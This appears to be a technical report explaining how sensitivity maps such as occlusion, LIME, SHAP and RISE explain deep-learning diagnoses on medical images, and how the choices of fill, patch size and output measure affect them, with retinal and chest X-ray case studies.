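# Sensitivity maps as explanations of deep learning diagnoses from medical images

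## What a sensitivity map is and which question it answers

A sensitivity map shows how a deep learning model's output would respond to changes in a particular image. Software calculates a number for each part of the image, turns the numbers into colours and lays the colours over the original, usually with red where a change would affect the output most. In medical imaging, the output is a finding such as pneumonia or a malignant tumour, and developers offer the map as an explanation of it. Many papers use the wider term saliency map, which covers any heat map showing how important each part of an image is to a prediction.

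*CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a model trained to detect pneumonia on frontal chest X-rays. One illustration shows the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia in several parts of the lungs, overlaid with a heat map. The model's output is "pneumonia". According to the caption, which a radiologist wrote, the model detects disease in the left lower and right upper lobes "to arrive at the pneumonia diagnosis". A second radiologist could check against the X-ray whether those lobes are diseased and whether the colours cover them. But nobody can tell from the picture whether the model reached its answer because of those lobes, since that depends on the network's arithmetic.

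The format has changed little since. *Explainable Deep Learning for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection in Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) shows a heat map alongside the model's confidence of 0.87 for an X-ray whose true diagnosis is pneumonia.

### From pixels to a score

A classifier takes an image, stored as a grid of brightness values, and returns a score for each possible finding. CheXNet, for example, shrinks every chest X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels, or about 50,000 values. A convolutional network slides small filters over the grid to produce new grids, called feature maps. Further layers filter these maps in turn, so later layers respond to larger and more complex patterns. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers. Each of its many layers then updates every patch's list with information from the other patches, using weights that set how much each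 one contributes.

In both designs the last layer boils everything down to one raw number per finding, the logit. A fixed function then squeezes the logit *z* into a probability between 0 and 1. For a single finding this is usually the sigmoid:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a logit of 1.9 gives 0.87. Training adjusts the network's weights until these outputs fit the labels on a large set of films (98,637 for CheXNet's pneumonia detector). Each label gives the disease for the whole film but not its position, so the model can use anything in the image that helps.

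A map computed from logits can look quite different from one computed from probabilities. The sigmoid is flat near the ends of its range, so a fall in the logit from 6 to 5 moves the probability only from 0.998 to 0.993, while an equal fall from 0.5 to −0.5 moves it from 0.62 to 0.38. A map computed from probabilities may therefore be almost blank on a film where the model is very confident. When the class probabilities must sum to one, the probability of one class can also rise merely because the others fell. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, optimised raw scores for that reason when they generated pictures of what a network had learned about a class.

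*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, points out that the probability expresses how strongly the model favours a prediction, and that a wrong prediction can have a high probability. The 0.87 therefore doesn't measure how far to trust the answer.

### The sensitivity question

Which change to this image would change this model's output, and by how much? Write *f* for the model's logit for one finding, *x* for the image and *x′* for an altered copy. The sensitivity to that alteration is

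*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x′*)

and a map repeats the subtraction for many alterations, each in a different place. Suppose a film has a logit of 1.9 for pneumonia. Software covers the right lower lobe and runs the model again, and the logit falls to 0.4, so that region gets the number 1.5. Covering the stomach bubble leaves the logit at 1.9, and the region gets 0. Covering a patch of clear left lung raises the logit to 2.2. That patch gets −0.3, because clear lung was counting against pneumonia.

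Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods share the idea of removing parts of the input. They describe each method by three choices: how to remove a part, which behaviour of the model to watch, and how to summarize each part's influence. They trace the reasoning to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike except that some factor is present in one and absent in the other. *Opportunities and obstacles for deep learning in biology and medicine* groups virtual mutations at single positions of a DNA sequence with masks over patches of an image, as two forms of perturbation, meaning a deliberate change to the input.

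A sensitivity map concerns one image, though people often read it as showing what the model relies on in general. A pneumonia model might respond to cloudy lung in one patient's film and to the edge of a monitoring lead in the next, and neither map alone would reveal the overall pattern. Simonyan and colleagues produced two kinds of picture and distinguished the artificial image that represents a class from the saliency map for a single photograph. To learn what a model relies on in general, a developer has to collect evidence from many films, including ones the model gets wrong.

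Sensitivity maps are also commonly mistaken for an answer to the question of where the disease is. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained networks to identify the type of brain tumour on MRI slices. For pituitary tumours, the networks were right about 94% of the time, yet the hottest point of the heat map fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of slices. Earlier work on the same dataset had shown that a model can tell the tumour type from information outside the tumour, such as the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. Akter and colleagues do not claim that their networks did this. The low figure could mean that the networks used something other than the tumour and the maps showed this correctly, or that the networks used the tumour and the maps failed to show it.

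### Faithfulness, localization and plausibility

Faithfulness is the degree to which a map shows what the model's output depends on. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) says a faithful map should mark every region that substantially influences the output, and no others. Localization is the degree to which a map falls on the place where experts see the disease. Researchers measure it against an expert-drawn outline or box. Plausibility is how convincing the map looks to a human reader.

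Terminology varies between papers. *Evaluating Explainability* (Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, uses "fidelity" for faithfulness and "plausibility" for agreement with expert annotations, measured by overlap. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "causal validity" (whether changing the region changes the prediction) from "causability" (whether the explanation fits what pathologists know). Measured overlap is also distinct from a reader's impression, since a map can impress a reader without overlapping any disease.

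An invented case shows the differences. A hospital's portable X-ray machine prints the word PORTABLE in the corner of each film. The sickest patients get portable films, so the word is correlated with pneumonia in the training data, and the model learns to respond to it. Such a feature is called a shortcut. A new patient has pneumonia in the right lower lobe, and the model returns a logit of 2.0. Erasing the word lowers the logit to −1.0, while covering the diseased lobe lowers it only to 1.9.

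Now imagine three programs that each draw a map for this film:

- Map A colours the printed word. It is faithful, it does not locate the disease, and a radiologist will find it absurd.
- Map B colours the right lower lobe. It locates the disease and looks convincing, but it is badly wrong about the model.
- Map C puts a soft glow over the base of the left lung. A hurried reader may accept it, because pneumonia often sits low in the lung, though this patient has no disease there and the model made no use of the area.

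Map A looks like a failure, but it is the most useful of the three because it exposes a broken model. Lago and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a map highlights patient information in the background and correctly reflects a flawed classifier. Map B is more worrying because, as the radiologists' review observes, nobody can distinguish it by inspection from a faithful map of a sound model.

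In real maps, too, better localization does not guarantee better faithfulness. Akter and colleagues added a training objective that encourages the heat map of a flipped or cropped slice to match the original slice's heat map after the same flip or crop. The share of slices with the hottest point inside the tumour rose from 27% to 36%, but on three tests of faithfulness the new models did better on one, worse on another and the same on the third. The experiment covers one dataset and one random seed, so it doesn't show how often localization and faithfulness diverge.

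In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) multiplies a map from the classifier by a map from a separate network trained without disease labels. The second map scores how unusual each patch looks compared with the same patch in other people's radiographs. The product overlapped radiologists' boxes better in an exploratory comparison, but it was the least faithful to the classifier of the three maps he tested. Its lower faithfulness is unsurprising because one of the two maps in the product describes a different network.

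### Kinds of map and the people who use them

The main families differ in how closely they stick to the sensitivity question.

- An occlusion map records the change in the score as software hides one region at a time, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) presented as a "sensitivity analysis of the classifier output".
- A gradient map, which Simonyan and colleagues proposed for deep image classifiers in the same year, colours each pixel by the rate at which the score changes with it.
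- Grad-CAM weights a network's internal feature maps by their effect on one class score and stretches the coarse result over the image.
- LIME hides many combinations of regions and fits a simple model to the scores that come back.
- An attention map displays the weights that a transformer gives to image patches, and is not itself a measure of sensitivity.
- A counterfactual image is a realistic altered version of the scan that changes the prediction.

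Occlusion, LIME and counterfactual images require rerunning the model on an altered input. A gradient applies the same idea to a vanishingly small change. Grad-CAM and attention maps are computed from values inside the network, and they need to be tested case by case to see whether they match the effect of changing the image. Grad-CAM maps are also coarser than they look. In *XAI-Guided Analysis of Residual Networks for Interpretable Pneumonia Detection* (2025), the software stretches a 7 by 7 map to 224 by 224 pixels, so each original cell covers a square 32 pixels wide.

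Developers use these maps to look for faults. *PulmoSight-XAI* (2026) applied seven methods, including occlusion, to a chest X-ray model with 14 possible outputs. For rarer findings such as lung lesions, the colour extended over other diseases in the same film. The paper interprets this as a sign that the imbalance in the training data still affected the model, which is a reasonable hypothesis to investigate. It also concludes from the maps that the predictions rest on relevant anatomy and not on quirks of the dataset. The maps give weaker support for this conclusion, because map B would also fit the anatomy well.

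A clinician has a single patient and wants to check one prediction. A heat map is one of several aids for doing this. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) presented physicians with a heat map, a bounding box, a written report and a chatbot. Lago and colleagues note that a developer wants to know why something went wrong in order to fix it, for example by collecting more data, while a user wants to know whether to rely on the output at all. Faithfulness is almost all that matters to the developer. The clinician needs the map both to be faithful and to highlight the disease, but can judge by eye only whether it highlights the disease.

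Finally, researchers hope to find signs of disease that nobody has described. *Big data and deep learning for RNA biology* lists new biomarkers among the benefits of interpreting models, though it covers molecular biology, not imaging. Localization is of little help here, because experts cannot have outlined a sign they do not know. A faithful map could point to a candidate, but researchers would then need separate evidence from patients to tell whether it is a real sign of disease or another artifact like the PORTABLE stamp.

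### Why the answer depends on the change, and concerns the model

Sensitivity is defined only for a chosen alteration, because the subtraction requires an altered image *x′*. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Robust XAI* reports that, for one photograph of a melanoma, a small shift of hue in one direction produced a probability of 0.85 and an equal shift in the other direction produced 0.58, with no part of the lesion hidden. A map made by blacking out squares one by one tests the effect of hiding parts of the image, so it could miss this dependence on colour.

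The way a region is hidden greatly affects the result. Poolpol and colleagues removed patches of breast MRI scans in the order that a Grad-CAM map ranked them and measured how fast the model's confidence fell, using the area under the confidence curve, where a lower value means a faster fall. When they painted the patches black, the Grad-CAM order scored 0.347, almost the same as the 0.355 for a random order. When they instead cut the patches out of the transformer's computation, using the same model and maps, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. They think the black squares probably disturbed the model wherever they fell, because black was far outside the normal range of intensities. A complete reading of a map therefore has to include the alteration, as in "replacing this region with black lowers the logit by 1.5", rather than just "this region is important".

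Both terms of the subtraction are also outputs of one model, so a different model can give a different map of the same film. Poolpol and colleagues' model classified only 57% of test scans correctly, but they still expect its maps to be faithful, because faithfulness is judged against the model as trained, not against the medical task.

CheXNet learned "pneumonia" from labels that software had extracted from radiologists' reports. Qiu cites a radiologist's later review of around 700 images from CheXNet's image collection and one other, which found that the share of positive labels that were correct was mostly 10 to 30 percentage points lower than documented. Strictly speaking, then, the model's score predicts which label the software would have produced for the film, and a sensitivity map shows what would change that prediction.

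## Hiding a region and running the model again

Occlusion is the most direct way to test how sensitive a model is to a region of an image. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus described the test for deep networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*. They had trained a network on 1.3 million photographs to recognise 1,000 kinds of object and wanted to know whether it identified the object itself or just used the surroundings.

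On a scan, the procedure runs like this:

1. Run the model on the untouched image *x* and store the score *f*(*x*).
2. Choose a patch size, a step (how far the patch moves each time) and a fill, such as uniform grey.
3. Put the patch in the top left corner, replacing the pixels of that region *r* with the fill.
4. Run the model on the altered copy and record *S*(*r*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *r* hidden).
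5. Restore the pixels, move the patch one step to the right and repeat. At the end of a row, go down one step and start again from the left.
6. Arrange the recorded numbers in a grid, stretch the grid over the image and colour it.

None of this requires access to the model's weights. Innani and colleagues point out that such methods therefore work even on a vendor's product whose internals outsiders cannot inspect.

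One of Zeiler and Fergus's photographs shows a Pomeranian with a ball. When the grey square covered the dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" dropped sharply. They also mapped the most probable label for each position of the square. It was still "Pomeranian" for most positions, but changed to "tennis ball" when the square covered the face and left the ball in view. They concluded that the network locates objects. Their figure has three photographs, which demonstrate the test but are too few to show how the network behaves across 1,000 classes.

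These maps follow two opposite colour conventions, and a reader who confuses them will mistake the background for the evidence. Zeiler and Fergus coloured each position in that figure by the probability that *remained* when it was hidden, so the important region is blue. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* (2017) also stresses that the colour at a region gives the result with that region hidden. A map of *S*(*r*) has the opposite colours. MATLAB's standard function, *occlusionSensitivity*, returns the change in the score, and high positive values mark regions that support the chosen class.

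### Counting the runs

The computing time depends on the number of patch positions, because the model runs once for each. For an image *W* pixels wide, a patch *k* pixels wide and a step of *s* pixels, there are (*W* − *k*)/*s* + 1 positions along each side. On a 224-pixel image, a 16-pixel patch with a 16-pixel step has 14 positions along each side and needs 196 runs. Halving the step to 8 pixels gives 27 positions along each side and 729 runs, and a 1-pixel step needs 43,681 runs. At 100 runs a second, these maps take about two seconds, seven seconds and seven minutes respectively. A CT scan adds a third dimension, so a 16-voxel cube moving 8 voxels at a time through a volume 224 voxels on each side needs 19,683 runs.

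A smaller step makes a smoother picture because the patches overlap and most pixels lie under several of them (four in the 729-run version). It doesn't make the test any finer, since each number still measures the effect of hiding a whole 16-pixel square.

A model that scores 14 findings returns all 14 scores on every run, so one set of runs is enough to make a map for each finding. Gradient maps, described later, estimate the effect of small changes with much less computation.

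### Patch size and lesion size

Suppose a chest X-ray covers a field 35 cm wide and the software shrinks it to 224 pixels across. Each pixel then covers about 1.6 mm, and a patch 16 pixels wide covers a 25 mm square. That patch can hide a 10 mm nodule along with a piece of rib and a blood vessel. If the score falls when all three are hidden, the map doesn't show which of them caused the drop.

A large area of pneumonia has the reverse problem. If it is 100 mm across, the patch hides only a sixteenth of it, and the model may return the same score from the rest. The map then looks faint where the disease is most obvious. It is sensible to repeat the map with two or three patch sizes and see which features appear each time.

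The patch needn't be square. *Analysis and Optimization of Convolutional Neural Network Architectures* also describes hiding superpixels, which are irregular regions of neighbouring pixels with similar colour. A superpixel can follow the edge of an organ or a lesion, but only if the program that divides up the image detects that edge. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) mentions a variant that fills the patch with random pixel values instead of grey.

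### Probability or logit

Step 4 doesn't specify which output to record. For classifiers, MathWorks' function uses the probability, as Zeiler and Fergus did. The logit is equally reasonable, but the two can rank regions differently because the sigmoid is flat near its ends.

Suppose hiding a region on one film lowers the probability from 0.99 to 0.95, and hiding a region on another film lowers it from 0.60 to 0.50. The second region matters more if the change is measured in probability (0.10 against 0.04), but the first matters far more if it is measured in logits, the logarithm of the odds (1.65 against 0.41). The odds fall from 99:1 to 19:1 on the first film, a factor of about five, and from 1.5:1 to 1:1 on the second.

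On a single film, the change for every region is measured from the same starting score, so the probability and the logit rank the regions in the same order as long as a sigmoid connects them. The choice between them depends on the purpose. If a hospital recalls every patient with a probability above 0.55, a fall from 0.60 to 0.50 changes what happens to the patient, but a fall from 0.99 to 0.95 doesn't. The logit is more useful to a developer who wants to know how much evidence the model draws from each region.

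The same test can also record a number from inside the network. Zeiler and Fergus recorded the feature map that responded most strongly to each photograph, and found that it could be sensitive to a different region than the class probability was. For a picture of a car, the strongest feature map responded to text on the bodywork, while the class probability was most sensitive to the wheel. A strong response inside the network therefore doesn't establish that the answer depends on it.

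### Two lesions that can replace each other

Occlusion hides one region at a time, and this causes its most serious failure. Imagine a film with two areas of pneumonia, A in the right lung and B in the left. Here is the model's output with each combination in view:

| Lesions in view | Probability of pneumonia | Logit |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.95 | 2.94 |
| A only | 0.92 | 2.44 |
| B only | 0.90 | 2.20 |
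| Neither | 0.10 | −2.20 |

Hiding lesion A alone lowers the probability by 0.05, and hiding lesion B alone lowers it by 0.03. Both lesions are nearly blank on the map. Hiding both lowers the probability by 0.85, which is almost all of it. Either lesion is enough for the model to give a high probability, so hiding one has little effect while the other is visible.

Logits don't solve this. The separate falls are 0.75 and 0.50, which add up to 1.25, and the joint fall is 5.14.

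Both small numbers correctly measure how much the model's output changes when one region is covered. If A were covered, the model would still give pneumonia a probability of 0.90. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from the blank map that the model ignored the lesions. This error can arise often with medical images, because disease often affects both lungs or both kidneys, or appears as dozens of similar spots.

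Occlusion can also overstate the importance of regions. Suppose the model's probability is 0.90 when two signs are both present and 0.10 when either or both are missing. Hiding either sign lowers the probability by 0.80, so the two drops add up to 1.60, even though hiding both signs together lowers it by only 0.80.

Testing pairs of patches would expose both problems, but 196 patches form 19,110 pairs, and three lesions would defeat the pairs too.

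A rule from game theory divides the credit more fairly. Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 for sharing a payoff among the players who produced it together. In an image, the regions are the players and the score is the payoff. The method starts with every region hidden, reveals them one by one, and credits each with the rise in the score when it appears. That credit depends on the order, so the method averages it over all possible orders.

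Two lesions can be restored in only two orders. If A is restored first, it raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.92, a gain of 0.82. If A is restored second, it raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.95, a gain of 0.05. The average gain is 0.435. For B the gains are 0.80 and 0.03, which average 0.415. These averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 0.85, the difference in probability between the full image and the one with both lesions hidden.

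However, they and occlusion measure different things. Nobody could predict from the figure of 0.435 that hiding A alone would barely change the model's output.

### Hiding many regions at once

LIME, SHAP and RISE all hide random combinations of regions, so each sometimes hides A and B together. They differ in how they turn the resulting scores into one number per region.

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed explaining any classifier by fitting a simple model to its behaviour near one input. For an image, the software usually cuts the picture into *n* superpixels and makes many copies with random superpixels hidden. A list *z* of ones and zeros records which superpixels are in view in each copy. The software then looks for a weighted sum

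*g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ

that comes close to the real scores, by minimising

Σ π(*z*) [*f*(*x* with *z* in view) − *g*(*z*)]² + Ω(*g*)

The weight π(*z*) is larger for copies that resemble the original, and Ω is a penalty that keeps the sum simple. The coefficient *w*ᵢ sets the colour of region *i*. *A Survey of Explainable AI* (2023) calls the aim "local fidelity", meaning that the sum has to match the classifier near the case being explained but may be quite wrong elsewhere.

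In the two-lesion film, with all four combinations weighted equally and no penalty, the coefficients are 0.435 and 0.415, the same as the Shapley values. But LIME normally gives less weight to copies that are more heavily altered. If the original gets a weight of 1, the copies with one lesion hidden get 0.5, and the copy with both hidden gets 0.1, the coefficients shrink to 0.20 and 0.18, even though the model and the film haven't changed. The user chooses these weights, and a reader can't see them in the finished map.

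SHAP applies Shapley's rule to machine learning models. Innani and colleagues describe its use in pathology, where the players can be cells, glands or regions of tissue. In general the value for region *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*f*(*S* and *i* in view) − *f*(*S* in view)]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of the other regions and |*S*| is the number of regions in the set. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the regions in *S* appear before *i*.

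The exact calculation needs a run for every combination of regions. That is about a million runs for 20 superpixels and roughly 10⁵⁹ for a grid of 196 patches, which no computer will ever complete. Software therefore estimates the values. One approach draws random orders, at a cost of about *n* runs each, so 100 orders of 196 patches take some 19,600 runs. Another, Kernel SHAP, fits the same kind of weighted sum as LIME but drops the penalty and uses the weights

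π(*z*) = (*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *k*) *k* (*n* − *k*)]

where *k* is the number of regions in view and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose them. It also forces the sum to match the score exactly when everything is in view and when everything is hidden. With those weights, the coefficients approach the Shapley values as the number of copies grows.

RISE, or Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation, does without the fitted sum. Covert and colleagues set out how it makes its masks. The software takes a coarse grid, drops each cell at random with a fixed probability, enlarges the grid to the size of the image and shifts it by a random amount. Enlarging it blurs the edges, so pixels near an edge are only partly dimmed. The software multiplies the image by each mask *M*, runs the model and calculates for each pixel

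*a*ᵢ = E[*f*(*x* ⊙ *M*) · *M*ᵢ] / E[*M*ᵢ]

Here ⊙ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication and E is the average over masks. Ignoring the masks' soft edges, the formula gives the average score over the copies in which pixel *i* stayed visible.

If each lesion in the example has an even chance of staying in view, a pixel in A scores 0.935, the average of 0.95 and 0.92. A pixel in B scores 0.925. A pixel of healthy lung scores about 0.72, the average of all four rows of the table. RISE therefore highlights both lesions, which occlusion left almost blank. Its scores are meaningful only relative to each other, because a region with no effect still scores about 0.72 here.

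In tests on photographs, *RISE* (2018) reports better results than earlier methods on automatic measures of whether the marked regions affect the score, but only competitive results on whether the map's peak falls on the object. The method requires many runs of the model, which Innani and colleagues put at thousands for each digitised pathology slide.

### Variation from one run to the next

An occlusion map is the same every time if the model and the fill involve no randomness. LIME, SHAP and RISE depend on a random sample, so a second run on the same film gives a somewhat different map.

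If software estimates the Shapley values for the two-lesion film from random orders, a single order gives A either 0.82 or 0.05. After 100 orders, the average for A has a standard error of about 0.04, twice the true gap between A and B. The map would then rank A above B only about six times in ten.

RISE has the same problem in healthy tissue. With 100 masks, about 50 leave a given spot of healthy lung visible. Some of those 50 hide both lesions and others don't, so the average for the spot has a standard error of about 0.05, and a few healthy spots will look warm by chance. With 1,000 masks the error falls to about 0.016, which is small compared with the gap of roughly 0.2 between the lesions and healthy lung. As with any average of random samples, halving the error takes four times as many runs.

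*Explaining What Machines See* (2025) credits RISE's soft masks with "smooth, noise-free saliency maps". The smoothness comes from enlarging a coarse grid, and the maps still contain chance variation. It appears as soft blobs, which a reader may find harder to recognise as noise than scattered dots. Fixing the random seed makes the map repeatable but no more accurate. Running the method several times with different seeds shows which features change from run to run, and those can be disregarded.

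### Retinal diseases with familiar signs

Two studies from 2018 used plain occlusion on eye diseases that specialists can recognise. Daniel Kermany, Kang Zhang and colleagues used optical coherence tomography (OCT), which bounces light off the retina to image a cross-section of its layers. Their network sorted scans into four groups: abnormal new blood vessels beneath the retina, swelling caused by diabetes, deposits called drusen, and no disease. According to *Artificial Intelligence Versus Clinicians in Disease Diagnosis*, a systematic review, the scans came from five centres in the United States and China.

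Shaw's *AI, Transfer Learning, and Retinal Disease* reports that the team trained the network on 108,312 scans from 4,686 patients and tested it on 1,000 scans from 633 patients. It was right 96.6% of the time, with a sensitivity of 97.8% and a specificity of 97.4%, and its referral decisions were about as good as those of six experienced ophthalmologists.

The team then ran occlusion tests to find the areas that mattered most to each diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence promotes the diagnosis and screening of diabetic retinopathy* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reproduces examples in which the highlighted areas mark the pathology in each of the three diseases. Shaw concludes that the tests confirmed that the system used accurate distinguishing features, but gives no count of the maps that specialists accepted or rejected. A few good examples and a general statement of success would be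 compatible with misses in one scan out of a hundred or in one out of five.

Zhang, the senior author, went further in Medical Xpress' *Artificial intelligence quickly and accurately diagnoses eye diseases and pneumonia* (2018), saying that occlusion testing shows where the computer "is looking" and increases trust in the diagnosis. If covering a pocket of fluid lowers the score, then the score does depend on what was there. But a region can also matter when covering it barely changes the score. For example, an eye often has many drusen, so covering one may change little even in a network that responds to nothing else.

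In the other study, *Performance of Deep Learning Architectures and Transfer Learning* (2018), Christopher, Belghith and colleagues trained networks to detect glaucoma damage in 14,822 photographs of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. The best network reached an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.91, meaning it had a 91% chance of giving a randomly chosen diseased eye a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one.

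Christopher and colleagues passed a blank window over every test image and averaged the resulting maps separately for healthy and diseased eyes. They had cropped each photograph around the centre of the disc and used only the right-eye orientation, so a given position in an average map corresponded to roughly the same part of the disc in every eye. The networks relied partly on the upper and lower parts of the disc, which clinicians also examine for glaucoma. An average over the whole test set is better evidence of how a network generally behaves than a few selected scans, but it hides any eyes for which the network behaved differently.

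### Dark adaptation and a 16 by 6 pixel window

Lee, Lee and colleagues (*Exploring a Structural Basis for Delayed Rod-Mediated Dark Adaptation*, 2020) used occlusion to look for a previously undescribed structural feature of the retina that accompanies slow dark adaptation. Dark adaptation is the eye's recovery of sensitivity to dim light after a bright flash, which takes some minutes. A slow recovery is an early warning of age-related macular degeneration. The team had 1,218 OCT scan volumes from 715 patients and trained networks to predict the recovery time in minutes from the scans.

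Before hiding anything, they narrowed the search by training networks that each received only a strip of 64 by 256 pixels from one position along the scan. They trained nine networks for each position, from different random starting points. Predictions were best for strips close to the centre of the macula. This is evidence about location that doesn't depend on any heat map, because a network cannot use tissue outside its strip. Over all positions, the predictions were off by 4.71 minutes on average and had a correlation of 0.69 with the measured times.

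At the best position, the team centred a window of 16 by 6 pixels on every pixel of the image. Each time, they filled the window with the average brightness of the pixels it covered and recorded the change in predicted recovery time, averaged over the nine networks. Red marked places where the change lengthened the predicted time, and blue marked places where it shortened it. A wide, short window suits the retina, whose layers run across the scan in thin bands. The method is thorough but takes many runs. A single 64 by 256 strip has 16,384 positions, so nine networks need about 147,000 runs. Since the output is a time in minutes, there is no need to choose between probability and logit.

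The maps highlighted two dark bands, one on either side of a bright layer called the ellipsoid zone. Replacing part of the upper band and its brighter edges with their average brightness lengthened the predicted recovery time. This replacement blurs the thin band, so the test shows how the prediction changes when the band becomes less distinct.

The team then examined scans from the test set and reported that the bands were more blurred in eyes that recovered slowly. The upper band also corresponds to a part of the light-sensitive cells that is known to shorten in macular degeneration. They got similar results with other window sizes and when they filled the window with black or shuffled pixels.

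This makes a good case for a candidate sign, but the case is weaker because the team judged the maps and the blurring by eye. A next step would be to measure the sharpness of the bands in new patients and test whether that measurement alone, without a network, predicts recovery time.

### Colorectal cancer in a photograph of the eye

Nobody can say what a correct map of the retina would look like for colorectal cancer, because most patients have no known sign of it in the eye. Only one inherited form comes with characteristic pigmented spots. *Deep Learning Discrimination of Colorectal Cancer using Retinal Fundus Photographs* (Jovovic, Popovic and colleagues, 2026) describes a network trained on photographs from UK Biobank, a large British research collection. The study used 800 photographs from people with a record of the cancer and 800 from people without one. On 240 test photographs, the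 AUC was 0.945, which is remarkably high for a disease in another organ.

They moved a square patch of constant value over each photograph and recorded how the predicted probability of cancer changed. They rescaled each resulting map to range from 0 to 1, averaged the maps and calculated what share of the total fell within a circle around the macula, the centre of the retina. The share was 52.1% for correctly identified patients with cancer and 50.9% for correctly identified people without it.

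The similarity of those two figures calls for caution, because one might expect the groups to differ if the network had found a sign of cancer in the macula. Jovovic and colleagues don't claim that it had. They had not aligned the photographs with one another, so they expected the average maps to emphasise the centre anyway. They read the percentages only as evidence that the network wasn't relying on uneven lighting at the edges.

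Even that reading is too strong. The 52% has to be compared with the share of the retina that the circle covers, because a completely even map would put exactly that share of its total inside the circle. Rescaling also stretches tiny changes over the same range as large ones. If a healthy person's photograph has a predicted probability of 0.05, covering a patch can lower it by at most 0.05, but the rescaled map can look as strong as one from a patient with cancer whose probability fell by 0.60. Regions with no effect also receive a positive value after rescaling whenever covering another region raises the score, and these values then count towards the total.

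The high AUC may have other explanations. The study did not separate patients photographed before their diagnosis from those photographed after it, so the network may have responded to the effects of chemotherapy. It may also have responded to age. A simple model based on age and vascular or heart disease reached an AUC of only 0.629, which the team takes as evidence that these factors do not explain the result. But ages varied much less among the people without cancer (a standard deviation of 3.4 years, against 6.6 for those with it). A logistic regression with a single term for age cannot use that difference in spread, while an image network that detects age from the retina could. The difference probably explains only part of the gap between the two AUCs.

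Occlusion cannot distinguish between these explanations, since cancer, treatment and age could all affect the same central region. Photographs taken years before diagnosis would help more, because they would rule out treatment as the cause.

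## Choosing what replaces the hidden region

When software covers part of a scan and the model's score falls, the patch may have removed evidence of the disease, or the fill may have disturbed the model. The drop in score alone can't distinguish the two. No patient's chest X-ray contains a black square, so training didn't prepare the model to score one sensibly. Black also usually indicates air on an X-ray, so a black square over the lung can resemble a pneumothorax, in which air collects around the lung and leaves a dark area without the usual fine markings. A white square can resemble dense pneumonia.

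Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) measured this effect on everyday photographs in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They blacked out patches of 16 by 16 pixels and counted how often the predicted class changed. The prediction of a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, soon changed even when they removed the least important patches first. When they masked random patches in a photograph of a flatworm, the network predicted "crossword puzzle", which the grid of black squares resembled. With a quarter of the image masked, most of the network's predictions had little to do with the original subject.

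They also made LIME maps with eight different fill colours. The top-ranked regions agreed between colours hardly better than random selections would, so the maps depended heavily on an arbitrary setting. A medical classifier may be more or less sensitive to the fill colour than a network trained on photographs, so developers have to measure this for each model. Innani and colleagues warn of the same problem in pathology, because a solid square on a slide does not resemble any tissue.

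### What each fill assumes

**Black** is a suitable replacement only if zero brightness carries no information, which isn't true when the disease is itself dark or empty. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*, give the example of oesophageal manometry, a recording of pressure in the gullet displayed as an image. Low values there can mean that the muscle isn't contracting, which is the disease. Painting that region black changes almost nothing, so the map stays blank where it should be strongest. Many programs also subtract the average brightness before they run the model, and pixels set to zero after that step are mid-grey rather than black.

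**The image mean** avoids extreme values but still leaves a flat patch with sharp edges. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cautions that a mean or any other fixed value doesn't necessarily remove information, because a model can respond to the pattern of the masks. On a chest X-ray, the mid-grey patch is also paler than healthy lung, so it can look like a hazy area of infection.

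**A blur** removes the evidence only if that evidence lies in fine detail. Geiger and colleagues blurred 512-pixel images with a standard deviation of 20 pixels, which is about 14 mm if the film covers 35 cm. That blur would leave a round 5 mm nodule with less than 2% of its contrast at the centre, but a round area of pneumonia 100 mm across would keep more than 99%. A map made with this fill could therefore miss the larger disease completely.

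**Random noise** has a speckled texture, and a model trained to find scarred lung may well respond to texture. The noise may therefore act as evidence, although it is used on the assumption that a region without structure carries none. The score also changes with each random draw, so the software has to average the scores from several draws.

**Inpainting** uses a generative model, trained to produce new images, to fill the hole with tissue that matches the surroundings. It assumes that the model can generate realistic healthy tissue there. If the hole lies in the middle of a large area of pneumonia, a model trained on sick patients may fill it with more pneumonia. Even a perfect model changes what the map measures, because the map now compares the region with a healthy version of itself. In this report's first example, a covered patch of clear lung got −0.3, but replacing it with equally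 clear lung would give it 0.

**Dropping the patch** is possible with a vision transformer, which can run on fewer patches. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) points out that a convolutional network needs a value at every pixel. The paper concludes that dropping patches causes no bias. The experiments by Jain and colleagues support the weaker claim that it causes much less bias, since their transformer usually gave the same answer even with large parts of the photograph removed. In the breast MRI experiment described earlier, dropping patches separated the Grad-CAM ranking from a random one, which black squares had not done.

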